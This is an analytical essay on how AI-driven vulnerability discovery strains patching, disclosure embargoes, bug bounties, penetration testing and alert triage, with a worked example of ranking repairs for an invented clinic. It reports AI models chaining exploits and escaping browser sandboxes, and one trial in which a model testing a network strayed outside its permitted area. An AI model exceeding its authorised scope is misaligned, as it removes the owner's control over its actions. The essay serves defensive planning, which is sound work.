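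The share has roughly halved since late 2023, so it has not been steady for long. If it was still 1.4% in mid-November, the total of 1,400 would include about 900 flaws first exploited after June, because Garrity had counted 495 by then. That is about 200 a month, up from about 80. The jump may not be real, since the 1.4% could be the first-half figure carried forward, and a small rounding error would change the estimate a lot.

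Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. According to Greig, Google counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, an increase of 67% per month. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, puts the growth at almost 100%, presumably from a different comparison. Google attributes the rise to quick exploitation of high-risk flaws rather than to a large number of new zero-days.

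The percentage also depends on which flaws are counted. CyberScoop reported VulnCheck's 2025 figure as 422 out of more than 40,000, or about 1%, which leaves out the older flaws that Garrity's ratio includes.

When the number of published flaws is growing, delays in noticing attacks lower the ratio of known exploited flaws to published flaws. Suppose that people publish 20,000 flaws every six months and attackers eventually use 2% of them. Defenders notice half of these attacks in the same six months and half in the next, so they notice 400 exploited flaws per period, or 2% of the 20,000. If publications then double to 40,000, defenders notice 400 of the new exploited flaws in that period and 200 from the period before. That makes 600, or 1.5% of 40,000, although attackers still eventually use 2% of flaws. With a median delay of 80 days, most attacks on flaws published in October and November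 2026 would not yet be on record.

Some attacks are never recorded. Google Threat Intelligence Group says that its zero-day figures cover only cases that were detected and disclosed. The first reports of the 495 exploited flaws in Garrity's count came from 79 sources, and two of the top six specialise in WordPress, a popular program for running websites. Defenders see most where they have sensors, and they have few in a laboratory system that runs in 40 hospitals. Attacks on such niche software are probably the easiest to miss.

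The share of published flaws that attackers exploit also falls whenever researchers use AI to publish thousands more. So a low share is good evidence that most patches can wait, but not that the danger is stable.

### When the attackers change

Patching by rank can protect much less even when the ranking stays in the right order. Suppose there are 50,000 flaws, and attackers exploit 10% of the 5,000 easy ones and 0.4% of the 45,000 hard ones. They then exploit 500 easy flaws and 180 hard ones, or 1.4% of the total. A team that quickly patches only the easy flaws fixes 74% of the exploited ones, with a tenth of the work of quickly patching every flaw.

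Now suppose that AI raises the share of hard flaws that attackers exploit from 0.4% to 2%. Attackers then use 900 of the 45,000 hard flaws, along with the same 500 easy ones. The team is still right to patch easy flaws first, because each is five times as likely to be attacked, but its old policy now covers only 36% of the exploited flaws. Retraining the forecast will eventually correct the 0.4% to 2%, once enough attacks have happened and been recorded. But the team still won't be able to predict which 900 hard flaws attackers will use unless the new attackers also have recognisable preferences.

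The data to June 2026 don't show such a change. VulnCheck found evidence of attacks on 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI (1.3%), about the same rate as for flaws in general. In the same six months, Flashpoint counted 4,015 flaws that came with working exploit code from the start, roughly eight times the number Garrity found newly exploited. The two companies count differently, but attackers evidently left most ready-made exploits alone. This fits both Saxe's view and the work-averse attacker model.

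A forecast trained on the past gives no warning before the change. FIRST had a similar problem predicting how many flaws people would publish. SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast* (2026) reports that in February FIRST put the median for the year at 59,427, with a 90% chance of a total between 30,012 and 117,673. If August's rate of 10,740 a month continued, the year's total would be about 116,000, close to the top of that range. FIRST did say that 70,000 to 100,000 was entirely possible, but a team that hired for the median would have prepared for about half the work.

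### New deadlines and overloaded databases

The US government has changed its own rules partly because of AI. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding order to civilian federal agencies, says that attackers' use of AI may further shorten the time between a patch and an attack. It sets deadlines according to four questions:

- Can the public reach the vulnerable machine?
- Is the flaw in the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities?
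- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Does the attacker gain total control, or only partial?

If a flaw meets all four criteria, the agency must fix it within three days and check whether somebody has already broken in, according to CyberScoop. The 2021 order that created the catalogue set a default of two weeks for recent flaws. Agencies have until 7 December 2026, 180 days from 10 June, to start meeting the new deadlines. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, gave its suppliers the same date to adopt matching rules.

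The order depends less on attackers being scarce than the old list did. A machine's exposure and the control an attacker would gain don't depend on how many skilled attackers there are, and the third question gives priority to the flaws best suited to easy mass attacks. Only the catalogue still depends on somebody having seen an attack. Since a flaw has to be in it to meet all four criteria, agencies can still have more time to patch an exposed server with an easily automated flaw until the first known victim appears. The order requires faster work on a few flaws but allows slower work on the rest, including putting off low-risk ones.

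FIRST released version 4.0 of CVSS in 2023, before AI could do much of this work. It separates the effort of getting around a system's defences from the conditions the target has to meet, which version 3.1 had combined under attack complexity. Those conditions are a better guide now, because a model can put in effort but can't change how the target is set up. Version 4.0 also lets a team adjust the score based on whether anyone has published or used an exploit. If the team records no known exploit, the score goes down, which brings back the assumption that building one takes a while. If the team leaves the question unanswered, the formula treats the flaw as already under attack, which is safer.

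All these methods need somebody to describe each flaw first. NIST, which runs the US National Vulnerability Database, fell far behind in 2024 and left thousands of entries without a score. The volume has since more than doubled. CISA now publishes its own answers to the last three of the four questions for every catalogued flaw, but leaves agencies to work out which machines are exposed. Water utilities with forgotten modems found that this can be the hardest question to answer.

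### The cost of patching everything at once

The number of fixes Microsoft releases shows why organisations don't install them all immediately. On 13 October 2026 the company released fixes for more than 1,400 flaws. In September it had fixed nearly 1,000, already about ten times the normal load. Krebs (2026), in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, writes that Microsoft credits language models with finding so many. The year's total had passed 4,000, and the previous record was 1,261, in 2020.

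At least 78 of the October flaws were critical, and attackers were already using one. Krebs quotes Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra, who recommends starting with the Microsoft flaws in CISA's catalogue, which had listed only 26 so far in 2026. Those 26 are under 1% of 4,000, so starting there is clearly right, but a team that patched only the listed flaws would always fix them after the first attack.

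Patching is less work than the number of flaws suggests. Microsoft combines most Windows fixes into one cumulative update per month, so a team doesn't have to run 1,400 separate tests. But the team also can't install the fix for one dangerous flaw without the hundreds of others in the same update. In practice, a ranking of flaws is mostly useful for deciding which machines to update first.

A bad update can do as much damage as an attack. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. It did so much harm because it reached customers worldwide before anyone noticed the fault. The update contained data for detecting threats rather than a patch, but patches that everybody installs immediately carry the same risk.

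Whether to wait therefore depends on both the risk of an outage from the patch and the risk of a break-in without it. Suppose, for illustration, that a week of testing reduces the chance of an outage from 2% to 0.5%, and that an outage costs $50,000. The week of testing then saves $750 on average. If a break-in would cost $500,000, waiting saves money only while the chance of a break-in through the unpatched flaws during that week is below 0.15%. That chance will usually be well below 0.15% for an office computer that outsiders can't reach, but far above it for a server on the public internet with a flaw like PaperCut's.

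If AI triples the chance of a break-in everywhere, the right decision changes only for machines where the chance used to be between 0.05% and 0.15%. Testing patches for a week before installing them probably still makes sense for the office computer, but it was already a mistake for the exposed server. An organisation that can do the same tests in a day can cut the wait from seven days to one and keep nearly all of the protection against outages.

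## Routines sized for a few human attackers

An organisation that installs every patch within a day is still exposed while the maintainer prepares the patch. Until the patch arrives, the organisation relies on an embargo, and the usual embargo length is reasonable only if few other people are looking for the same flaw. Bug bounties, yearly penetration tests and human review of alerts also depend on attackers being few and slow.

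### Ninety days of secrecy

Researchers who report a flaw commonly give the maintainer 90 days before they publish the details. Anthropic allows up to 135 days for flaws that its models find. Waiting is safe only if nobody else finds the flaw in that time, or if anyone who does neither reveals nor exploits it.

Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the American research institute RAND, estimated how often others find a secret flaw. They had rare access to a private group's collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws that the group was still keeping secret. If the risk is constant, the chance that someone else finds a flaw within t days is:

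1 − (1 − 0.057)^(s × t/365)

Here s is the amount of searching as a multiple of that in the RAND data. With s = 1, the chance over 90 days is 1.4%. With s = 20, it is 25%, and an embargo would have to end after four and a half days to bring the chance back to 1.4%.

Twenty is an assumption, but a plausible one. Reports to the Linux kernel's security list grew roughly twentyfold in about two years. According to Willison, the maintainer of rclone, a file-copying program, received about 20 reports in the project's first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026. That is about 240 times the old rate. Report counts are only a rough guide to searching, though, because one person with a good tool can send dozens.

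The 5.7% is a rough estimate. It is a median over yearly periods, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. The median measured directly over 90-day periods was 0.87%, lower than the 1.4% from the formula. But Ablon and Bogart estimate that an exploit survives 6.9 years on average before somebody discloses the flaw. If the risk is constant, the chance of disclosure is about 13.5% a year, more than twice the 5.7% figure.

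Others put the risk higher still. Herr, Schneier and Morris found that people independently discovered 15% to 20% of flaws at least twice within a year, and 20% of Android flaws within 90 days, according to Schneier on Security's *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery*. Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* notes that the two studies measured slightly different things. RAND tracked flaws that a private group was hiding, while Herr, Schneier and Morris counted repeated reports of flaws in software such as Android and Chrome. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown of Exodus, which had supplied a zero-day to a law enforcement customer, put the average life of a zero-day at closer to one year.

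| Estimate | Found by others within 90 days | With twenty times the searching |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, measured over 90 days | 0.87% | 16% |
| RAND, from 5.7% a year | 1.4% | 25% |
| RAND, from an average life of 6.9 years | 3.5% | 51% |
| Herr, Schneier and Morris, from 15–20% a year | 4–5% | 55–67% |
| Herr, Schneier and Morris, Android only | 20% | 99% |
| Brown, from an average life of one year | 22% | 99% |

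The last column assumes that each discovery is independent of the others. Ablon and Bogart warned in 2017 that researchers using the same techniques could find many of the same flaws, even deeply buried ones. Researchers who run similar models over the same code are doing just that, so a flaw that one of them finds with a model is probably easier than average for the next one to find.

Attackers who found a flaw also used to need time to write an exploit for it. In the RAND data, the median time from finding a flaw to having a working exploit was 22 days, so someone who found a flaw on day 80 of an embargo would usually have finished after the patch came out. In September 2026 the security firm Calif said that, working with AI, it had found a flaw in the messaging app WeChat and written the first exploit in about two days.

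### The PHP leak

PHP is a programming language that by some estimates runs more than 70% of websites. In October 2026 its developers fixed two critical flaws that could let a stranger run programs on a web server. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that a developer had noticed the first signs of one of them in 2024, when nobody knew how to exploit it. Every possible fix had drawbacks, the security team could not agree on one, and the work stalled repeatedly.

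On 11 August 2026, Calif reported a way to exploit the problem, and OpenAI independently reported the same root cause. Wiz found it on 19 August with the help of two AI models, according to the timeline that Willison quotes. Within nine days, three organisations had found a problem that PHP's own developers had not found in two years. Calif was auditing PHP as part of an OpenAI programme, so it and OpenAI may have used similar tools, but an attacker could have done so too.

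Krazit (2026) writes in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that the companies tried to keep the flaws secret until patches were ready because AI models can produce exploits so quickly. They planned to publish on 22 October. On the afternoon of 20 October, the flaws' catalogue numbers began circulating online with a wrong release time and an exaggerated severity score, but no technical details. In response, the PHP project publicly announced the release and brought it forward by a day. Calif then published a video of its exploit by mistake and deleted it, but copies spread and helped others build exploits before the patches came out. The PHP Foundation says that Chainguard, a software supplier, broke the embargo (Gooding, 2026, *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*).

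Secrecy may have failed before the leak. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the patches, about three days before the catalogue numbers leaked. Either somebody else had found the flaws or the secret had got out earlier. Many website owners took their sites offline to be safe. Others spent the day of the release working out whether they ran PHP.

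When more people independently discover a vulnerability under embargo, more people can leak it. If each of five organisations has a 2% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one does is almost 10%. Shortening the embargo is also risky, because fixes to central parts of a program are hard to get right. One of the October fixes was incomplete even after 71 days of work. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the project had to repair it in November.

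The blog Open Source Security argued in May 2026 that "the age of security embargoes is over", because open-source projects have no practical way to decide which of their many users to warn, and their developers mostly want to publish a fix and get back to other work. This is probably right for many small projects. Willison reports that Anil Madhavapeddy, who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, shared a fix for discussion and saw suspicious probes of the project's website within about ten minutes. But the PHP embargo kept the details from the public for more than two months, and without it the first exploits might have appeared in August, when there was no patch. A short embargo among a few people can still be worthwhile, though a fixed period of 90 days is much harder to defend.

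### "Nobody but us"

Intelligence agencies sometimes keep a security flaw secret for years so that they can use it. The flaw also leaves their own country's computers exposed, so they have to believe no adversary will find it. American officials call this assumption "nobody but us", or NOBUS.

RAND's results seemed to support it. Ablon told CyberScoop, in *Zero-day study*, that stockpiling could be more viable than people commonly believed. But she cautioned that the study could count only discoveries that somebody made public. If a rival agency had found the same flaw and kept it to itself, RAND would have recorded the flaw as still secret. Michael Daniel, who as a White House official helped design the American process for deciding which flaws to disclose, said its designers kept in mind that "anything we could discover, someone else might also discover".

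If outsiders find and disclose 5.7% of secretly held flaws each year, a flaw that an agency keeps for five years has a 25% chance of being disclosed. With twenty times as much searching, the chance is 69% after one year and more than 99% after five. Herr, Schneier and Morris suggested in 2017 that rediscovery of flaws held by the US government could account for up to a third of the zero-days that defenders caught in use each year. Their calculation depends on a guess about how many flaws the National Security Agency held, because that number is secret.

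Theft can also end an agency's monopoly on an exploit. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a stolen NSA exploit for Windows, and a month later the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread.

An agency can more safely assume that others won't be able to use the same attack when the attack depends on something other than rare skill, such as a tap on a particular undersea cable. Most people can't carry out an attack like that, however good their AI models are. A coding mistake in an ordinary program has no such barrier, so the case for telling the maintainer about it gets stronger as these mistakes become easier to find.

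### Rewards for scarce finders

A *bug bounty* is a payment to anyone who reports a valid flaw. It assumes that finding flaws is hard enough to need a reward and that people who have found nothing won't go to the trouble of writing a convincing report.

Herley's condition for attackers also applies to people hunting for bounties. If a report has a chance p of being valid, a reward of R is worth pursuing when p × R is greater than the cost of preparing the report. Suppose the reward is $5,000. If a report takes $500 worth of work, the chance of success has to be above 10%. If a model writes it for $5, anything above 0.1% is worth sending. A maintainer who spends an hour on each report could then spend a thousand hours for every real flaw. (These figures are illustrative.)

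Curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the project's bug bounty payments in January 2026 because it had received so many invented or mistaken AI-written reports during 2025. By April, he said, the false reports had practically stopped, and he was spending hours a day on a large number of mostly good ones. Many described real bugs that did not affect security. Ending the bounty may have helped deter careless reporters, but the models had also improved, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the change.

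Reports of real flaws can also exhaust a bounty fund, because each one earns a payment. The Internet Bug Bounty, a shared fund that paid for reports on many open-source projects, paused its payouts in 2026. Node.js, a widely used system for running programs on web servers, had relied on the fund since 2016 and stopped offering rewards.

Report quality varies a lot between projects. Rclone's maintainer found something worth looking at in about 75% of the reports he received. Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, counts 15 published flaws since July and 106 reports the team closed as invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce. PHP uses models to group reports with the same cause, but a person still decides every case. Daubois points out that ruling out a model's report of a crash that nobody can reproduce takes as long as confirming a real bug.

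Duplicate reports also hurt honest bug hunters, because most bounties pay only the first person to report a flaw. If five people find the same flaw in the same week, each earns a fifth of the reward on average, so careful work pays less.

Open Source Security predicts that the profit in bug hunting will fall to almost nothing because bounties "only exist because vulnerabilities were scarce", though it says critical flaws may stay scarce. The top of the market showed little sign of collapse in 2025. That October, Apple doubled its highest reward to $2 million, for exploit chains as sophisticated as those in commercial spyware. The increase came six months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but it suggests that companies will keep paying for rare, complete attacks while paying less, or nothing, for ordinary bugs.

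### A penetration test once a year

Many organisations hire penetration testers once a year. The payment card industry's security standard, for example, requires a test at least every twelve months and after any significant change. Skilled testers are expensive, and a yearly test is reasonable if attackers seldom examine the same systems closely.

Suppose that a mistake opens a hole at a random time between two tests and that the next test always finds it. If attackers would find it at an average rate of λ times per testing interval, the chance that they get there first is:

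1 − (1 − e^(−λ))/λ

If attackers need five years on average, λ is 0.2 for a yearly test and the chance is about 9%. If they search twenty times as hard, λ is 4 and the chance is about 75%. Monthly tests would reduce it to 15%, and a test every 18 days would return it to 9%.

AI makes frequent testing cheaper. Carlini and colleagues reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview wrote exploits in hours that expert penetration testers said would have taken them weeks. Irregular recommends using models to test systems continuously. But a model can't yet fully replace human testers. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, the model working alone strayed outside the permitted area and never reached the internal network. An organisation that lets a model test its live systems every week has to control where the model can go.

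### More alerts than analysts

Security software raises an alert when it detects something suspicious, such as a login from an unusual country, and an analyst decides whether it matters, a process called *triage*. Irregular expects triage to be the first thing to fail inside organisations, because more attacks, deliberate noise from attackers and growing legitimate activity will all add alerts, while the number of analysts stays the same.

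A team of five who each review alerts for six hours a day, spending 20 minutes on each alert, can handle 90 a day. The team can keep up with 80 alerts a day, but at 110 the backlog grows by 20 a day and reaches 600 after 30 working days. If the team works through alerts in order, a new one then waits nearly seven working days, during which a ransomware gang could complete its attack.

Delays begin before the team reaches its limit, because alerts arrive in bursts. In a simple queueing model of a busy team, the average wait is roughly 1/(c − a) days, where c is the number of alerts the team can handle per day and a is the number that arrive. If the team can handle 90 alerts a day, a 10% increase in arrivals, from 80 to 88, lengthens the average wait from about a tenth of a working day to half a day.

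Most teams would keep the queue from growing forever by ignoring the alerts that look least serious. This works only if attackers' alerts look more serious than the rest. If the team instead ignored 20 of the 110 alerts each day at random, it would miss 18% of the attacks that its software had detected. A model that correctly closed 60% of the alerts would leave 44 for people to read. Even if it also wrongly closed one real attack in ten, the team would miss fewer attacks than by ignoring alerts at random. But attackers can practise against a model, so its error rate may rise.

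Irregular offers no measurements for its claim that alert triage breaks first. The clearest overload so far is in the handling of vulnerability reports, which can also arrive faster than people can review them. GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code, used to assign a catalogue number to a newly reported flaw in two or three days. By August 2026, the open-source project rclone was waiting three or four weeks. Many small firms have no analysts of their own, so in their case Irregular's warning applies mainly to the companies that monitor their networks.

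### Friction and hard barriers

Some defences work mostly by wasting an attacker's time. Carlini and colleagues expect these to become considerably weaker, because a model run at large scale gets through tedious steps quickly. They contrast such *friction* with *hard barriers*, which an attacker can't get past through patience alone.

Suppose an attack takes ten tedious steps, each requiring $500 worth of an expert's time. If a model can do each step for $2, the total cost falls from $5,000 to $20, and ten more steps would add only another $20. A strong encryption key would still offer protection because there are too many possible keys to try, however little each guess costs.

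| Control | What the attacker needs | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Unlisted internet address | A scan | Friction |
| *Obfuscation* (deliberately confusing code) | Time to read it | Friction |
| Hardware login key | The device itself, or a way around the login | Hard barrier |
| Sound encryption with a strong key | The key, or a flaw in the program that uses it | Hard barrier |
| Enforced separation, such as a one-way gateway | Physical access, or a mistake in the setup | Hard barrier |
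| Memory randomisation | A leaked address, or unlimited guesses | Disputed |
| Sandbox | A flaw in the sandbox or in what lies beneath it | Disputed |

A hardware login key is a small device that uses a stored secret to sign a fresh message from the website at each login. The signature covers the website's real address, so a signature given to a fake site is useless on the real one. Even if a model writes a perfect phishing email, it can't get in that way. It might get in by persuading the help desk to reset the account, so the key's protection also depends on the recovery procedure.

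The long-term security of cryptography is less certain than a table can show. In October 2026 the cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quotes, estimated a 15% chance that people will in practice lose confidence in today's public-key encryption. Public-key methods such as RSA let strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret. His estimate is a personal guess, but his reasoning is worth taking seriously. He argues that AI can produce surprises much faster than people can replace standards, so only those who prepare in advance will recover well.

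### Memory randomisation and sandboxes

Carlini and colleagues count two memory protections as hard barriers. Memory randomisation puts parts of a program or operating system at unpredictable places in memory, so an attacker who can overwrite memory doesn't know which address to target. W^X prevents any part of memory from being both writable and executable, so an attacker can't simply write in new instructions and run them.

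Their own results show that attackers can get around both. Mythos Preview defeated randomisation in the Linux kernel by using one flaw to read an address and another to write to it. It built nearly a dozen working attacks this way, each combining two to four flaws. In the FreeBSD operating system, it got around W^X with a well-known technique, running instructions already in memory in a new order. FreeBSD does not randomise the position of its kernel, and another standard protection did not cover the faulty code, though someone reading the code might have assumed it did.

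Whether randomisation is friction depends partly on what happens after a wrong guess. Suppose there are 65,536 possible positions and the program picks a new one after every crash. An attacker who can try ten times a second needs under two hours on average. If each wrong guess crashes the whole machine for two minutes, the same attack takes about 91 days, and somebody will surely notice. An attacker with a second flaw that leaks the address doesn't need to guess. Randomisation then adds only the effort of finding that second flaw, and models are making flaws easier to find.

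Experts therefore disagree partly because they have different attackers in mind. OpenBSD's developers, who keep these protections permanently switched on, also argue that they catch programs that start to misbehave, and that somebody has to fix the underlying bugs because users can't turn the protections off. Sceptics reply that each protection slows programs down or breaks something, and that its supporters often say it "raises the bar" without measuring by how much. That objection is stronger now, because how much harder a protection made an attack used to depend on the price of an expert's time.

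A sandbox is closer to enforced separation. It limits what a compromised program can do, however skilled the attacker, but it is software and can have flaws. Mythos Preview combined four flaws in one browser attack and escaped two layers of sandbox. It failed to escape Firefox's sandbox by an old route because Mozilla had redesigned that part. The two results differed because of how much code each sandbox exposed to the program inside it, which designers can reduce.

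Several imperfect barriers can still stop an attack when combined. Mythos Preview found flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not turned any of them into a working remote attack. The UK's AI Security Institute found in April that the model could not reliably attack hardened networks on its own, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*.

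Those results are eight months old, and the ability to combine flaws has since spread. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview's ability to build complete attacks from separate pieces concerned them most. By late September, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of trials on an internal Anthropic test, compared with 6% for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 had never succeeded on that test.

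## How to reorder defences

Few organisations can fix everything at once. When attackers are no longer scarce, some systems that were safe to leave alone become urgent, and others can wait a little longer. An owner can work out the new order of fixes in four steps.

### Four steps

The first step is to write down what each system's safety depends on. One server may rely on a strong login and weekly updates, while another may rely only on its program being rare and nobody ever having broken in. Making the list can also reveal forgotten connections, such as the water utilities' unrecorded modems.

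The second step is to stop counting obscurity, low value and a lack of past incidents as protection. This means estimating the chance of a break-in as if attackers already understood the system and thought it worth attacking, not assuming that a break-in is certain. Protection that would stop an expert, such as a strong encryption key, still counts in full. So does having no network connection, if somebody has checked that there really is none.

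The third step is to rank the possible repairs by how much loss each prevents per dollar:

p × L × r / C

Here p is the yearly probability of a break-in, L is the loss it would cause, r is the share of that risk the repair removes, and C is the repair's cost. Reachability affects p, because a system on the public internet faces far more attempts than one reachable only from inside the building. L should include harm to other people, such as patients whose records leak. A severity score such as CVSS can't replace this calculation, because it leaves out the cost of the repair and what this particular owner stands to lose.

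The fourth step is to choose a repair. Removing a system that nobody needs is usually best, because it then needs no more upkeep. If people need the system but not its connection to other networks, the owner can isolate it. Replacement suits systems whose makers no longer support them, and patching suits supported systems that have to stay connected. The owner should also prepare to recover, because any of these repairs can fail.

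### An invented clinic

Suppose a clinic has a scheduling application that a contractor wrote years ago, an email service, and controllers for its heating, ventilation and medicine refrigerators. Suppose also that each repair removes the whole risk, so r is 1. The clinic and its figures are invented.

| | Scheduling application | Email | Building controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What its safety rested on | Few users, no known break-in | A large provider, two-factor authentication | Obscure equipment, little to steal |
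| Loss from a break-in | $400,000 | $1 million | $2 million |
| Yearly probability, old guess | 1% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Yearly probability, new guess | 8% | 6% | 3% |
| Cost of the repair | $20,000 | $40,000 | $30,000 |
| Loss avoided per dollar, old guess | 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.13 |
| Loss avoided per dollar, new guess | 1.6 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

For the controllers, 3% of $2 million is $60,000 a year, twice the cost of the repair. With the old guesses, the clinic would have spent its money on email and left the other two alone, but the new guesses reverse the order, so email comes last.

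Protecting email is worth slightly more than before. The probability of a break-in rises by only one percentage point because mass attackers were already trying every day, so email's safety never depended much on attackers being scarce. For the controllers, the probability rises fifteenfold because obscurity had provided nearly all their protection.

If its budget is fixed, the clinic should compare combinations of repairs rather than just follow the ranking. With $70,000, it could repair the top-ranked systems in order, the controllers and then the scheduling application, for a total of $50,000. That would avoid $92,000 of expected loss a year, but the remaining $20,000 would not be enough to repair email. Repairing the controllers and email would use the whole $70,000 and avoid $120,000 a year.

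The ratios also count only the first year. If every repair lasted five years and the risks stayed constant, each ratio would be five times as large. The order would stay the same, but the scheduling repair would have broken even under the old guess too.

### How much depends on the guesses

Small errors in the estimated probabilities can change the new order. If the controllers' true yearly probability is 2.2% instead of 3%, their ratio falls from 2.0 to 1.47 and they drop from first place to last. That is the difference between a break-in every 45 years and one every 33 years on average, which no clinic could detect from its own experience. The scheduling application falls behind email if its probability is below 7.5%.

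An error that affects all three guesses equally does less harm. If every new probability is twice the true one, the correct ratios are half as large, at 0.8, 0.75 and 1.0, and the order is unchanged. The danger is being wrong about one system and right about another, which is likely here because people have decades of data on attacks against email and hardly any on attacks against a clinic's ventilation.

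If the clinic thinks the controllers' probability could be from 1% to 5%, their ratio could be from 0.67 to 3.3. For email, a range of 5% to 7% gives a ratio of 1.25 to 1.75. The controllers may be a much better or much worse purchase than email, which is a reasonable purchase throughout its range.

The assumption that repairs work completely matters just as much. If the controllers' repair removes only 70% of the risk, their ratio is 1.4, below that of a perfect email repair. Suppliers rarely give an honest value for r, the share of risk removed, when they quote a price, so the clinic should ask what an intruder could still do after the repair.

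### Equipment that nobody can patch

Some systems near the top of the new list will be unpatched. The maker may have gone out of business or stopped supporting the product, or the owner may be putting off updates to avoid interruptions. Industrial equipment can also react badly to unexpected messages, as Sabin points out, so even a failed attack may disrupt it. For the same reason, an owner should not scan a controller with an ordinary office vulnerability scanner.

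For old equipment, isolation has an advantage over patching because it keeps out both clumsy and skilled attacks. The owner can find every connection to the equipment and remove those that nobody needs. To protect the remaining connections, the owner can put a newer device in front of the old one and set it to accept commands from a single named computer and block everything else. The owner can also change default passwords at almost no cost.

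A cheap partial repair often makes an expensive complete one much less urgent. Suppose the clinic can disconnect its controllers from the internet for $2,000, and this removes two thirds of the risk. With the new guess, that avoids $40,000 in losses a year, or $20 for every dollar spent. Only $20,000 a year of risk remains, so the $30,000 replacement would avoid just $0.67 for every dollar and can probably wait until the controllers wear out.

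Preparing to recover reduces the loss from an attack rather than its probability. If a tested backup and a spare controller would cut the damage from $2 million to $500,000, they would lower the expected loss as much as reducing the yearly probability from 3% to 0.75%. They also help after a bad update or a burst pipe.

*America's Water Systems Are Under Attack. We Are Not Ready* (Noyes, 2026) reports that an attack last summer affected a pump at the water treatment plant in Braham, a small Minnesota city. Crews isolated the system, restored a backup and had the plant running in around 90 minutes. To recover like this, an owner needs more than a backup of the office computers. They also need a copy of each controller's program and settings, stored where an intruder can't change it, and somebody who has practised loading it.

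### Safer languages and AI audits without security staff

The clinic has no security staff, so it may hope that better technology will protect it. One option is to rewrite old programs in a *memory-safe* language, which rules out most memory errors. This used to take programmers years, but *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a proposal to automate it.

A clinic can do very little of this itself, because it has no source code for its email service or its controllers. It may have the code of the scheduling application, but such web applications are usually written in a memory-safe language already. React is written in one, and its React2Shell vulnerability still scored 10.0 for severity. Memory safety doesn't stop a program from running an attacker's instructions when its own logic allows that, and it doesn't make a controller check who is sending a command. The clinic benefits mainly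 when large suppliers rewrite the software it rents or buys, since it then only has to install the new version.

AI-assisted auditing offers the clinic more. If a scan found a serious flaw in the scheduling application, the clinic would have a good reason to replace it. Repairing it would probably mean hiring a contractor, who would cost far more than the scan.

Open-source maintainers have the same problem on a larger scale. In October 2026, Anthropic announced its Cyber Mission, which includes OSS Scanner, a service that regularly scans open-source projects for free (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) notes that a model generates the reports, which go unreviewed to maintainers who opt in. Anthropic also conceded in its announcement that its earlier work with partners had found many vulnerabilities but had not yet reduced cyber risk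 enough.

Irregular suggests using AI to monitor security settings, which may suit small organisations better. Sound settings tend to become less secure as people add accounts, or open connections for a contractor and forget to close them. A model can check for such changes continuously and flag the risky ones. An office manager can often fix these by closing an account or a connection. Irregular wants AI to support old principles, such as making sure that one stolen password doesn't open everything, rather than replace them.

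### What governments advised in 2026

Official advice from this year mostly recommends the same repairs as the fourth step. The Five Eyes are Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, which share intelligence. On 22 June the heads of their cyber security agencies, including CISA and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), published a joint warning about frontier AI. They wrote in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date in months, and gave business leaders five things to do:

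- limit access and outside connections, and isolate systems that don't need to be exposed;
- patch faster, especially operational systems with long update cycles;
- deal with old systems that no longer get support;
- strengthen logins and review who has access to what;
- test response plans and assume that break-ins will happen.

The agency heads say these actions are "not new, but are now urgent". They don't rank the actions or discuss cost, so a clinic with $50,000 to spend still has to choose among them.

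The NCSC had already warned in May about a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI exposes old flaws in every kind of software. Computer Weekly quotes Ollie Whitehouse of the NCSC as expecting a "forced correction" of *technical debt*, the problems left by old shortcuts and postponed maintenance. For an organisation without security staff, the practical response is to turn on automatic updates wherever a failed update would be merely annoying, and save staff time for systems where a failure would be more serious.

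NCSC New Zealand gives the most conservative advice. Its *Frontier AI* (2026) tells network defenders that the best line of defence "remains effective security controls" and asks them to check that theirs are still adequate.

Very little of this is compulsory. CISA's three-day deadline for fixing the most dangerous flaws binds only federal agencies. In the summer it advised water utilities to disconnect controllers from the internet where feasible and use better passwords, but did not require them to. A joint statement by the Bank of England, the Treasury and the FCA, which regulates financial firms in Britain, stresses quick recovery from disruption but adds that it is not meant to introduce new expectations.

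### Free help for utilities and hospitals

Advice is little use to a town whose only water engineer has other duties too. So after the summer's attacks on water systems, several organisations began offering services instead.

| Programme | Who runs it | Who can get help | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water Watch Center | A rural water association and DEF CON Franklin, a group of volunteer hackers | Water utilities serving fewer than 10,000 people | Utilities in 26 states |
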